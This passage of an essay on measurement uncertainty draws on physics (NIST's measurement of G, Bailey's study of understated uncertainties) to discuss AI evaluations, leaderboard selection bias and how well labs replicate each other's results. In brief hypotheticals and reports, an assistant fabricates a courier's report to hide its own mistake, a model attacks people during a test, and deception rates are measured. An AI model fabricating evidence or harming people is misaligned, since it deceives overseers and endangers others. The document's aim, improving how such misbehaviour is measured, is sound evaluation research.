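Most of the gain comes from the first few prompts, so disclosing "only" five attempts doesn't make the bias negligible.

The same thing can happen when a developer tests several versions of a model. Suppose the developer in the invented case had ten versions, each with a true flagged rate of 15%. With clustering, each measured rate would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the versions' errors were independent, the lowest of the ten rates would average about 11.5%, so selection alone could produce a reported 12.0%. But the versions would all respond to the same scenarios, so they would probably share some error, and shared error doesn't affect which version has the lowest rate. With a correlation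 of 0.5 between their errors, the lowest rate would average about 12.5%.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this kind of calculation on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the one that scored best on a small set of questions was selected. In nine settings, with between 8 and 256 questions, the gap between the selected version's gain on those questions and its gain on new ones was about as large as a statistical model of random noise predicted.

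Evaluators can still look for the best prompt if they measure its score on new items. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing a shortlist of prompts and then repeatedly splitting a separate set of items in two. One part sets each prompt's weight, and the other provides the score. The average score over the splits estimates how well this method of choosing prompts performs on new items.

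### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The best-known case of this problem in AI involves Chatbot Arena, which rates each model by its wins and losses in people's votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for images. Companies could publish the best variant's score and withhold the others.

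Messing used the formula above to estimate how many rating points a developer could gain by luck from 27 variants. The standard deviation came from resampling 4,676 real matches (a median of 163 per model), so it included the noise from judges and prompts described under uncertainty budgets. Messing also projected the gains at 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model first appears on the live leaderboard.

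| Who scores the matches | Gain with the sampled matches | Gain with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| One LLM judge with one prompt | 56 points | 41 points |
| Human voters | 45 points | 10 points |
| Average of three LLM judges and five prompts | 32 points | 7 points |

More votes greatly reduce the gain with human voters. They help much less with a single LLM judge, whose bias does not average out.

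Chatbot Arena uses human votes, so 10 points is a better guide than 56 to what Meta might have gained by luck. Arena, which runs the site, gave a similar figure of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes in its reply to Singh and colleagues, and said the bias fades as new votes arrive after release. The simulations by Singh and colleagues suggested larger gains, but they are hard to rely on. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another, and Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ.

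Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is about 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary noise, but a company that could withhold the lower rating would still have moved up several places.

Arena argues that choosing the best variant is legitimate because the site is meant to help developers find their best models. This is reasonable when the variants really differ and the company releases the one it tested. With Llama 4, the public could not download the version that earned the high rating. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made clear that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder reports that the version without the customisation performed significantly worse. A correction for luck would not have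 revealed that the tested and released versions were different. After the criticism, Arena planned that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's rating would be marked as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes.

### Rankings of many models

A leaderboard can exaggerate the winner's score even if every company submits one model and publishes the result. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied this effect on SWE-bench Verified, which had 500 tasks and 173 entries, two of which tied for first place with 79.2%. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the entries again, and compared each new winner's score on the drawn tasks with its score on all 500. The average excess, scaled down because the real test has more tasks, was 0.9 percentage points, so their corrected score for the leaders is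 78.3%.

The correction is small, but it matters for claims of progress. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. In the random draws, the top two entries each came first only about 30% of the time, and the third-place entry came first 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading group because the data could not clearly separate them.

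The method was checked on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top-ranked model's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Keeping the test items sealed doesn't prevent this bias, because it comes from the limited number of tasks.

### Rates and existence

In an automated audit, one language model invents thousands of scenarios to test another, and a judge picks out the most alarming transcripts for people to read. If the auditing model changes its scenarios in response to what it finds, evaluators cannot easily count how many different possibilities it has searched. Physicists have the same problem when they use a flexible machine-learning model to look for anything unusual in their data, because the model can flag a chance fluctuation anywhere in the data as a signal.

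Grosso and colleagues describe three remedies: running the whole search on simulated data without a signal, making the model less flexible, and searching one part of the data but testing the finding on another. Evaluators could adapt the first by running the same audit on an older model they know well. If the worst transcripts from both models are equally alarming, the audit has not shown that the new model is worse. They could adapt the third by using the audit only to find scenarios, then rerunning them.

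Whether a correction is needed depends on the claim. Suppose an audit of 10,000 scenarios finds one in which the shop's assistant invents a courier's report to hide its own mistake. That one case is enough to show that the model can fabricate evidence, however many scenarios the audit tried. Physicists usually cannot tell which events in a bump came from a new particle and which came from the background, but a reviewer can read a transcript and see what the model did. The reviewer does have to confirm that the flag is correct, since the hypothetical judge would wrongly flag about 400 of 10,000 honest responses, and check that the harness didn't supply the false report.

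The same transcript does not show how often the model fabricates evidence. The audit looked for scenarios that would provoke bad behaviour, so the share of alarming transcripts would probably overstate the rate in ordinary use. Evaluators can estimate the rate in this scenario by running it another 200 times and leaving out the original response, because they selected it for being bad. If the model fabricates a report in 60 of the new runs, the rate is about 30%. If it fabricates none, the original case is still real, but the rate is probably below 2%. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require a random sample of ordinary conversations.

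One case can justify action when the harm is serious, as when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during AISI's test. For milder behaviour, a single case may mean little, because a model will produce many odd responses by chance if evaluators search for long enough. The size of the search also matters when comparing models. If two models each misbehave in one of every 10,000 scenarios, an audit of 10,000 scenarios has a 63% chance of finding a case and an audit of 1,000 has a 10% chance, so the developer that searched less would be more likely to report a clean result.

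## Replication with independent apparatus

An evaluator who finds an alarming scenario can run it another 200 times, but all 200 runs will go through the same harness and judge. If either is faulty, every run will be wrong in the same way. Physicists look for such errors by asking other people to repeat the measurement, preferably with different equipment.

### Three ways to measure again

A technician who weighs a stone twice on one balance in one afternoon *repeats* the measurement. The scatter between the readings reveals random error. If a second laboratory borrows the balance and weighs the stone in another building, it *reproduces* the measurement with the same equipment. This can expose a draughty room, a careless technician or a mistake in the calculation, but a balance that reads 1% too high will do so in both buildings. Finding that error requires a *different method* of measuring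 the mass, whose errors have different causes.

An ordinary balance compares one weight with another. A *Kibble balance* holds a weight up with an electromagnetic force, and the physicist calculates its mass from electrical measurements and the fixed value of the Planck constant, without needing a reference weight. *First international comparison of three different tabletop Kibble balances* (Konrad, Arumugam and colleagues, July 2026) describes how two sets of weights from different makers, in six sizes from 1 mg to 10 g, travelled between two German institutes and NIST. The makers' accredited laboratories also weighed them conventionally. The three Kibble teams worked without knowing the makers' results or each other's, and a program compared all the results at a meeting in November 2025. The results generally agreed well. An error common to all of them is unlikely, because it would have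 to affect electrical and conventional weighing by similar amounts.

### NIST's measurement of the gravitational constant

The gravitational constant, *G*, sets the strength of gravity. Two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ a distance *r* apart attract each other with a force of *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*². The force between objects small enough for a laboratory is tiny, and measurements of *G* have disagreed for decades. CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for the physical constants, gives *G* as (6.67430 ± 0.00015) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².

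The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) measured *G* twice and got higher values. Its first result, published in 2001, was 6.67559, and its second, as corrected in 2014, was 6.67554. *Precision measurement of the Newtonian gravitational constant* notes that BIPM had rebuilt or replaced most of the apparatus in between. The close agreement showed that BIPM could repeat its own result, but it did not rule out an error caused by the shared design or the laboratory.

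In 2016, BIPM sent its apparatus to NIST, where Stephan Schlamminger's team spent ten years repeating the measurement of *G*. Schlamminger told The Debrief, in *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade*, that nobody had repeated a *G* experiment before. The apparatus is a *torsion balance*. Four metal cylinders rest on a disk that hangs from a thin metal strip inside a vacuum chamber, and four larger cylinders stand on a carousel around them. When the carousel turns, the outer cylinders pull the inner ones sideways and the strip twists.

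The team measured this pull in two ways. In the *free mode*, they let the strip twist and measured the angle. In the *servo mode*, they applied a voltage to electrodes beside the inner cylinders, so that an electrical force cancelled the gravitational one and the disk stayed still. The voltage indicated the strength of the pull. Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues explain in *Determination of the Gravitational Constant Using a BIPM Balance* (2022) that the two modes have very different systematic errors. The modes still share some errors, though. For example, underestimating a single distance by one micron could affect both. The team calculated that this mistake could shift *G* by more than a dozen parts per million (ppm), according to Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over “big G”* (2026).

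Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* reports that the NIST team also replaced the disk with one whose top and bottom were exactly parallel, rewrote the control software, and ran the experiment with sapphire cylinders as well as copper ones. If the two materials gave different results, something other than gravity was probably affecting the measurement.

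Schlamminger worried about unconsciously steering the result towards the French value. According to NIST's announcement, his colleague Patrick Abbott therefore subtracted a secret number from the measured weights of some of the cylinders and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022, but realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it during a conference talk on 11 July 2024. To match the French result, the number had to be negative and fairly large. It was negative but too large in magnitude, and *G* came out well below the French value.

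The team published its result in the journal *Metrologia* in April 2026, but NIST's pages give two different values for it. The announcement gives the published value, 6.67387, which Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* reports with an uncertainty of ± 0.00038. The abstract in NIST's publication record for the paper, Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026), *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020. That abstract is probably from an earlier draft, since the record also leaves out one of the paper's authors, the statistician Antonio Possolo.

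If so, the stated uncertainty more than doubled after the envelope was opened. Rothleitner and Schlamminger (2025), in *Activities of Working Group 13 “Newtonian Constant of Gravitation, G”*, give a preliminary figure of 24 ppm from the 2024 conference. The figure is 30 ppm in the draft and 57 ppm in the published paper. The team says in the paper that it added a *dark uncertainty*, an allowance for scatter between its own datasets that no known source of error explained. It calls the larger total "a more complete accounting of systematic limits".

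The four combinations of material and mode show why the team needed this allowance. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, lists them from the paper:

| Cylinders | *G* in servo mode | *G* in free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 6.673642 (± 23 ppm) | 6.674021 (± 30 ppm) |
| Sapphire | 6.672637 (± 38 ppm) | 6.673636 (± 94 ppm) |

In servo mode, the copper and sapphire results are 151 ppm apart, although NIST's announcement describes them as virtually identical. The highest and lowest of the four values differ by 207 ppm, almost as much as the 250 ppm between NIST's final result and BIPM's.

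The free mode gave the higher value for both materials. Kumar compared the torque (twisting force) in the two modes and found that it was always about 1.9 piconewton metres higher in the free mode, although gravity pulls on the sapphire cylinders less than half as strongly as on the copper ones. The weaker pull on sapphire makes the same extra torque a larger share of the total, so it would shift *G* by about 61 ppm for copper and 137 ppm for sapphire. A miscalibrated voltmeter would shift both by the same percentage, which fits the data much worse (χ² is 12.1, compared with 1.1 for the fixed torque, where about 3 is expected).

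The team could not have seen this pattern with one mode or one material. But the pattern doesn't identify the cause, or even which mode is wrong. Kumar also had to treat the four torque differences as independent, because the paper gives no correlations for them. The extra torque explains only part of the scatter. Even if the extra torque is entirely an error in the servo mode, correcting for it would leave the copper and sapphire results 75 ppm apart.

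### The gap between NIST and BIPM

The difference between the two laboratories' results is 0.00167. If their errors are independent, its standard uncertainty is √(0.00038² + 0.00016²), or 0.00041, so the results disagree by about four standard uncertainties. With the draft's value and smaller uncertainty, they would have disagreed by more than seven. The errors are probably not fully independent, because the laboratories used the same balance. An error that shifts both results equally cancels in the difference, so the disagreement may exceed four standard uncertainties.

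The cause must be something that differed between the two experiments. NIST found one candidate, a small torque that arises when the gas left in the vacuum chamber is slightly warmer on one side. BIPM's uncertainty budget did not include it. A later laboratory can only investigate conditions that the first one recorded, and Schlamminger told The Debrief that too little information exists about the temperatures and vacuum pressure in the French laboratory to be sure whether the torque accounts for the whole difference. He said it probably doesn't.

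If NIST had confirmed the French value, physicists could have ruled out many local errors but not a fault in the balance's design. The disagreement is in some ways more informative, because it shows that at least one of two careful laboratories missed an error much larger than its estimated uncertainty.

NIST's value differs from CODATA's by only about one standard uncertainty, although Hunt, in *A new experiment deepens the mystery over gravitational constant, Big G*, describes it as at odds with CODATA's as well. The difference is small relative to CODATA's uncertainty because the committee has already enlarged that uncertainty to allow for the disagreements between experiments.

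### The Birge ratio and CODATA's factor of 3.9

CODATA's value for *G* combines sixteen measurements. Physicists test whether such a set is consistent with the *Birge ratio*,

*R* = √[χ²/(*n* − 1)], where χ² = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²/*u*ᵢ².

Here *x*ᵢ is each of the *n* results, *u*ᵢ is its standard uncertainty and *x̄* is their weighted average, in which more precise results count for more. If the uncertainties are right and the errors are independent, the ratio should be close to 1. For the sixteen measurements of *G*, Kumar calculates a χ² of 195.7, after allowing for the published correlations between experiments. The Birge ratio is therefore √(195.7/15), or 3.6, which means the results scatter more than three times as widely as their uncertainties imply.

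CODATA multiplies all sixteen uncertainties by 3.9. This *expansion factor* is larger than the Birge ratio, which describes the typical disagreement, because CODATA chooses it so that no result is more than two enlarged uncertainties from the recommended value. A single outlier can therefore determine the factor. *G* is an extreme case, but according to *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (2026), CODATA also enlarges the uncertainties in data for the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, by a factor of 2.5.

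Multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor changes the uncertainty of the weighted average but not the average itself. Without the factor, CODATA's uncertainty for *G* would be about 6 ppm instead of 22 ppm.

BIPM's second result is one of the worst outliers, but removing it lowers the Birge ratio only to 3.1. Rothleitner and Schlamminger cannot identify any systematic error that depends on the method either. They report that the results spread over about 100 ppm, while the best experiments have reported uncertainties of about 12 ppm. Results from a single group can also disagree. In 2018, a Chinese team operated a torsion pendulum in two different ways and got values of 6.674184 and 6.674484, each with an uncertainty of 0.000078. If their errors are independent, the two results differ by 2.7 standard uncertainties.

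An alternative to CODATA's common factor is to add the same dark uncertainty to every result in quadrature. A factor of 3.9 turns uncertainties of 12 and 150 ppm into 47 and 585 ppm. Adding a dark uncertainty of 100 ppm turns them into about 101 and 180 ppm, so the more precise experiment loses most of its advantage. Kumar finds that a common factor describes the sixteen results somewhat better, though sixteen results are too few to show which method is right.

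Both methods increase the uncertainty even of results that were already close to the average. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives each measurement its own dark uncertainty, which depends partly on how far the measurement lies from the consensus. The resulting value for *G* is 6.67408 ± 0.00024. This approach tends to add less uncertainty to experiments that agree with one another, which is reasonable if most of them are right but risky if they share an error.

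Kumar also asked whether NIST's four results fit the earlier measurements, leaving out BIPM's second result because NIST used the same balance. With the uncertainties as reported, a discrepancy this large would have about a 1 in 80 million chance of occurring. If all the uncertainties, including NIST's, are tripled, the chance is 38%. Enlarging only the uncertainty of the earlier average raises it to about 1 in 4 million. NIST's results therefore fit the earlier measurements only if its four uncertainty budgets were too small by about the same factor as everyone else's. The scatter among NIST's results, with a Birge-type ratio of 2.9, supports that assumption.

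### Joint tests of AI models

Evaluators have begun to work across laboratories too, although few of their exercises were designed to check whether two teams get the same number. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has run three joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, hallucination and several languages. In the second, Singapore's institute led a group that tested two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about five kinds of harm. LLM judges and people both graded the responses. The third, in July 2025, covered the risk that agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks, and was meant mainly to compare testing methods.

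Such exercises are good at exposing practical problems, such as a judge that is less reliable in some languages than in others, but are less suited to measuring disagreement between laboratories. If a model seems less safe in Telugu than in French, the cause could be the model, the translation or the graders. Two institutes would have to test the same language separately to find out how much of the difference comes from the testers.

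In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety and alignment tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that the reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse.

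The exchange was closer to measuring with a different method than to repeating a measurement. Anthropic's tests could reveal behaviour in o3 that OpenAI had not thought to look for. But neither company reran the other's tests, so the exchange couldn't show whether OpenAI's published scores were right. A rival developer is independent but not neutral, because it tends to design its tests around the weaknesses and habits of its own models, and its harness may suit those models better.

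A rerun of a developer's evaluation gives two scores to compare. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. When Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025, it scored about 10%. With 180 problems in the first test and 290 in the second, the gap is about four standard errors. But the problem sets differed, OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer, and the released o3 was not the model OpenAI had tested in December. Both scores could have been correct for what each team measured. The mismatch between Anthropic's Terminal-Bench scores and the official leaderboard came partly from different resource limits.

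A second AI laboratory can copy far more of the first one's apparatus than NIST could. It can download the same items and harness, and send the responses to the same judge. This makes a rerun cheap, but each shared part is one that the rerun cannot check:

| What the second laboratory changes | What it can expose | Errors that remain shared |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the random sampling | Random error on the same items | All systematic errors |
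| Staff, servers and analysis | Crashes, wrong settings, mistakes in calculation | Faulty items, harness and judge |
| Harness and judge as well | Effects of tools and resource limits, judge's bias | Faulty or leaked items, test cues in the prompts |
| Scenarios as well | Narrow or unrepresentative scenarios | A shared misunderstanding of the behaviour |

Shared test items can mislead many laboratories at once. If about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, as OpenAI estimated, everyone who runs the benchmark will give too low a score to a model that solves them properly. A shared judge can do the same. Mistral Large wrongly ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen 2.5 in Fiedler's biology test, and ten laboratories using that judge would probably have agreed on the wrong order. Many evaluators also run their tests in Inspect, software from AISI. It is open source, so faults are easier to find,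 but any that remain could affect all of those evaluators.

Judges from different companies may not be independent, because they may have learned from similar text and have the same preference for long or confident answers. Evaluators can check this by comparing two judges' mistakes on responses that people have labelled. For example, two judges might each wrongly flag 16 of 400 honest responses (4%). If their mistakes are independent, they should both wrongly flag fewer than one of the 400 on average (0.16%). If they both wrongly flag the same 10, the second judge is largely repeating the first one's errors.

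### A second laboratory measures deception

Suppose a second laboratory tests the model from the invented deception evaluation. The laboratory writes its own 500 scenarios using the same definition of deception, and runs them with its own harness and judge. The judge flags 105 responses, or 21.0%, compared with 12.0% in the first laboratory. The simple standard errors are 1.82 and 1.45 percentage points, so the difference of 9.0 points has a standard error of 2.33 points. The results therefore differ by 3.9 standard errors, and a journalist might reasonably report that one laboratory had made a mistake.

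The first laboratory's full uncertainty budget gave a corrected deception rate of 13.5 ± 4.0%. If the second laboratory's gives 22.0 ± 3.5%, the difference is now 8.5 points with a standard uncertainty of √(4.0² + 3.5²), or 5.3 points, so the results are only 1.6 standard uncertainties apart.

Organisers of laboratory comparisons often use the *normalised error*, which divides the difference by the expanded uncertainties:

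*E* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√(*U*₁² + *U*₂²).

By convention, the laboratories agree if *E* is between −1 and 1. At *k* = 2, the expanded uncertainties here are 8.0 and 7.0 points, so the size of *E* is 8.5/10.6, or 0.80, which counts as agreement.

This agreement is weak evidence that the laboratories are measuring the same thing. They would have passed with any difference up to 10.6 points. If the two tests had true rates 8.5 points apart, perhaps because one harness gave the model more chances to lie, this comparison would detect the difference only about one time in three. A laboratory can also make agreement more likely by claiming a larger uncertainty. Organisers should therefore publish the uncertainties beside *E* and decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

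The calculation also assumes that the two laboratories' errors are independent. If the second laboratory had reused the first one's opening paragraph about the shop, the errors from prompt wording and test cues would be identical in both results and would cancel in the difference. The standard uncertainty of the difference would fall from 5.3 to 3.8 points, and *E* would rise to 1.12, so the same two results would count as a disagreement.

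The laboratories can combine their results if their errors are independent and both accept that they measured the same quantity. The weighted average is 18.3%, with a standard uncertainty of 2.6 points. The chance that the true rate exceeds the developer's 15% limit is slightly more than one in three based on the first laboratory's result alone, and about 90% based on the combined result. A second measurement could therefore reverse a release decision even though the two laboratories formally agree.

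Before averaging, the laboratories should try to find the source of the gap, as NIST did by varying the mode and the material separately. The easiest step is to exchange transcripts and have each judge grade the other laboratory's responses. Suppose the second judge flags 90 of the first laboratory's 500 responses, or 18.0%, where the first judge flagged 60. The change of judge then accounts for 6 of the 9 points between the raw rates, and the scenarios and harness account for the other 3. People could label the responses on which the judges differ to find out which judge makes more mistakes. To separate the effect of the scenarios from that of the harness, the second laboratory would have to run the first one's scenarios in its own harness.

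## How often physicists understate their uncertainties

Combining the two laboratories' measurements of deception gave a rate of 18.3 ± 2.6%, which implied about a 90% chance that the true rate exceeds the developer's limit. That probability is only as reliable as the laboratories' uncertainty budgets. Physicists have far more practice at writing such budgets, yet their measurements of the gravitational constant differ by several times their stated uncertainties. Researchers have compared thousands of published results with later values and with each other to find out how often uncertainties are understated.

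### Old results and later values

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff checked physicists' reported uncertainties using the *surprise index*, the percentage of true values that fall outside a 98% interval. They used the best modern values in place of the true ones. If errors follow a normal distribution, the interval extends 2.33 standard uncertainties on either side of the estimate, and the index should be 2%.

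For 306 estimates of particle properties, the index was 7%, or about 21 surprises where 6 would be expected. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, it ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. A single surprise in a set of 14 gives 7%, so chance could explain the lowest figures but not the median.

The US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP, 2008) discusses these results alongside experiments in which people gave ranges for non-technical quantities. The surprise index in those experiments ranged from 5% to 50%, so the physicists did not do clearly better. This matters for the Type B entries in a budget, such as the evaluators' range of 0 to 6 points for the effect of test cues, because those entries depend on the same kind of judgement.

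*On the probability distribution of the experimental results* (Bukhvostov, 1997) made a larger comparison, using 933 measurements from the 1978 tables of particle properties. It treated the 1994 value as the truth if its uncertainty was at least 2.5 times smaller. Of the 933 measurements, 65 (7.0%) were wrong by more than three standard uncertainties, whereas a normal distribution predicts two or three such errors.

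Most of the uncertainties were roughly the right size, but a minority of results were badly wrong, so multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor would not have fixed this. If the physicists had understated all their uncertainties threefold, about 74% of the results would have been more than one stated uncertainty from the truth, but only about 40% were.

### Bailey's 41,000 measurements

The largest study of this kind is *Not Normal*, by the physicist David Bailey (2017). It covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and *interlaboratory studies*, in which many laboratories measure the same thing and compare results. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements with clearly stated uncertainties.

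Bailey did not need to know the true values, because the method compares measurements in pairs. For two results *x*₁ and *x*₂ with standard uncertainties *u*₁ and *u*₂, the normalised difference is

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂|/√(*u*₁² + *u*₂²).

If the uncertainties are right and the errors are independent and normal, *z* should exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and should exceed 5 in fewer than one pair in a million.

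| Measurements | Pairs with *z* above 2 | Pairs with *z* above 5 | Value of *z* that 95% of pairs stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Key comparisons between national laboratories | 23% | 6.2% | 5.7 |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
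| All interlaboratory studies | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

These are shares of pairs, and one bad result makes every pair that contains it disagree. If one of five laboratories is badly wrong, 4 of the 10 pairs will disagree. The share of bad results is therefore probably about half the share of bad pairs, or roughly 6% for the interlaboratory studies, which is still very high for errors of this size.

Some of the failures were blunders. Bailey notes that in a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31. But *z* was also above 5 in 6.2% of pairs in the key comparisons, where national laboratories measure important standards.

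The differences follow a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Bailey fitted them with Student's *t*-distribution, which looks like a bell curve with thicker tails. The tails get thinner as the parameter ν (nu) increases, and the distribution approaches the normal when ν is very large. For most of the data, the fitted ν was between about 1.6 and 3.5.

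A few bad results are enough to produce a heavy tail. Suppose that 95% of results have correct uncertainties and the other 5% have uncertainties ten times too small. About 35% of all results will then be more than one stated uncertainty from the truth, close to the 32% expected under a normal distribution. But about 3% will be more than five stated uncertainties away, over 50,000 times as many as under a normal distribution. Someone who checked only typical results would conclude that the uncertainties were correct.

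Medicine did about as well as physics in the comparison, although patients vary far more than particles do. Physicists' results are usually more precise, but Bailey was testing whether the stated uncertainties matched the disagreements between results. Medical uncertainties may be easier to get right because random error makes up so much of them. In the median case, a group had 100 patients and 16% of them had the outcome. The standard error is then 3.7 percentage points, so a systematic error of one point would be hard to notice.

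The worst disagreement in the medical data concerned how often two kinds of whooping cough vaccine cause fever. Bailey attributes it to differences in the study populations and in how researchers defined and reported minor side effects. Evaluators who count deceptive answers have a similar problem with definitions.

### Dark uncertainty and its causes

The chemists Thompson and Ellison coined the term *dark uncertainty* for unexplained scatter like that in the measurements of *G*. In 6 of the 28 key comparisons they studied, the results scattered more than five times as widely as expected. Merkatas and colleagues point out that such scatter means the laboratories either overlooked sources of uncertainty or were measuring different things.

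Suppose three more laboratories test the model from the invented deception evaluation, and the five corrected rates are 13.5%, 22.0%, 9.0%, 26.0% and 17.0%, each with a standard uncertainty of about 4.0 points. The rates have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. If the budgets were complete, scatter this large would occur only about 2% of the time. The dark uncertainty is √(6.7² − 4.0²), or 5.4 points, which is larger than any single line in the first laboratory's budget. The average rate is 17.5%, and including the dark uncertainty raises its standard uncertainty from 1.8 to 3.0 points. Five results give only a rough estimate, because a standard deviation based on five values is uncertain by about 35%.

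Dark uncertainty can come from effects that nobody has thought of. Several radioactive half-lives measured at NIST disagreed with other laboratories' results for years, until someone discovered that a ring for positioning the samples had been slowly slipping for 35 years. No uncertainty budget had included this slippage. The total of an uncertainty budget is therefore best read as a lower bound, unless the budget overestimates the sources it lists.

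Laboratories can also share assumptions. Bailey found that physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published further apart, which suggests that shared methods or expectations influence them. Physicists use blind analysis partly to guard against the same bias towards accepted values. Comparing measurements cannot reveal an error they all share, so Bailey treats the observed rates of disagreement as lower bounds too.

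Physicists may also stop looking for faults too early, because they tend to investigate only if their checks disagree by more than the stated uncertainty. A large error is likely to show up in one of these checks, but it can go unnoticed if there are only a few or if none of them changes the condition responsible. Bailey built a mathematical model of this process that produces distributions very close to the observed ones. In a simple version of the model, ν equals the number of independent checks. The values of ν for most of the data would then correspond to only two or three independent checks, even though physicists often report many more. Checks that share equipment, people and theory are not fully independent, so they count for less.

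Bailey finds several other explanations insufficient. Old, crude experiments are not the main cause, because 93% of the interlaboratory data were less than 16 years old. Journals could distort the distribution by publishing only striking results, but they would have to reject millions of studies to produce one false 5σ result from normal errors.

Physicists can understate their uncertainties by a larger factor when their measurements are more precise. Measurements of nuclear lifetimes with stated uncertainties above 0.5% typically disagreed by about as much as those uncertainties implied. For measurements with smaller stated uncertainties, the typical disagreement was nearly twice what the uncertainties implied. As physicists reduce the errors they know about, the errors they have missed make up more of the total. Very large AI evaluations that rely on a single judge have the same problem.

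### Thresholds when the tails are heavy

Heavy tails hardly change the probability of exceeding a limit that is close to the estimate. The first laboratory's corrected deception rate is 13.5 ± 4.0%. The chance that the true rate exceeds 15% is about 35% with normal errors and about 37% with a *t*-distribution with ν = 2.

The choice of error distribution matters more for values far from the estimate. The chance that the true rate exceeds 33.5%, five standard uncertainties above the estimate, is about one in 3.5 million with normal errors and about one in 50 with ν = 2. A developer who wants 99.9% confidence that a rate is below a limit needs a margin of 3.1 standard uncertainties with normal errors and 22 with ν = 2. These figures are only illustrative, because a percentage cannot exceed 100 and nobody knows what value of ν would suit AI evaluations. But they show that a claim of 99.9% confidence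 depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tail, which a single evaluation cannot test.

The same caution applies to comparisons between laboratories. The two laboratories' raw deception rates, 12.0% and 21.0%, differed by 3.9 standard errors. The probability of a difference at least that large is about 0.01% under a normal distribution, but about 6% under a *t*-distribution with ν = 2. Random error alone is very unlikely to explain the gap, but an overlooked difference between the two tests would still be an ordinary explanation.

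In particle physics, 95% of disagreements between measurements are smaller than 3.7 standard uncertainties. Bailey thinks the record supports the field's 5σ rule for scientists who want to be wrong less than 5% of the time. An evaluator could adopt the same threshold for an alarming claim, but should not describe the risk of error as one in 3.5 million.

### Building a track record

The lightest tails in Bailey's data came from six national laboratories measuring physical standards such as mass and length. Their ν was about 10, at which roughly one pair of measurements in 2,000 would have *z* above 5. These laboratories share their methods and compare results regularly. When the same six made chemical measurements, such as mercury in salmon, ν was only about 2. Skilled staff and regular comparisons evidently do not guarantee reliable uncertainties for more complicated materials.

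AI evaluators have no comparable record, because few of them publish full budgets and fewer still measure the same thing independently. A collection of 100 independent comparisons would be enough to start. About 5 of them should have *z* above 2 if their budgets are complete, compared with about 16 if the budgets are like those in particle physics and about 35 if they are like those in the interlaboratory studies. Measuring the tails would take more comparisons, because even at particle physics' rate of 2.4%, there is a 9% chance that none of the 100 would have *z* above 5.

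Once such a record exists, evaluators could use it to adjust the uncertainties of new results. *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) recommends multiplying estimated uncertainties by a default safety factor based on past errors in the same field. Bukhvostov's results suggest that a single factor would be too large for most results and too small for the worst ones, so evaluators should publish the original uncertainty budget beside the adjusted total.

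Larger uncertainties also have a drawback. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, asks whether physicists should favour safety over precision when they state an uncertainty, and proposes a view of accuracy as something science achieves gradually by correcting errors. Very cautious uncertainties would slow that process. If the two laboratories that measured deception both doubled their uncertainties to be safe, their rates could differ by 21.3 points instead of 10.6 and still count as agreeing. The laboratories would then have less reason to look for a fault in either test.

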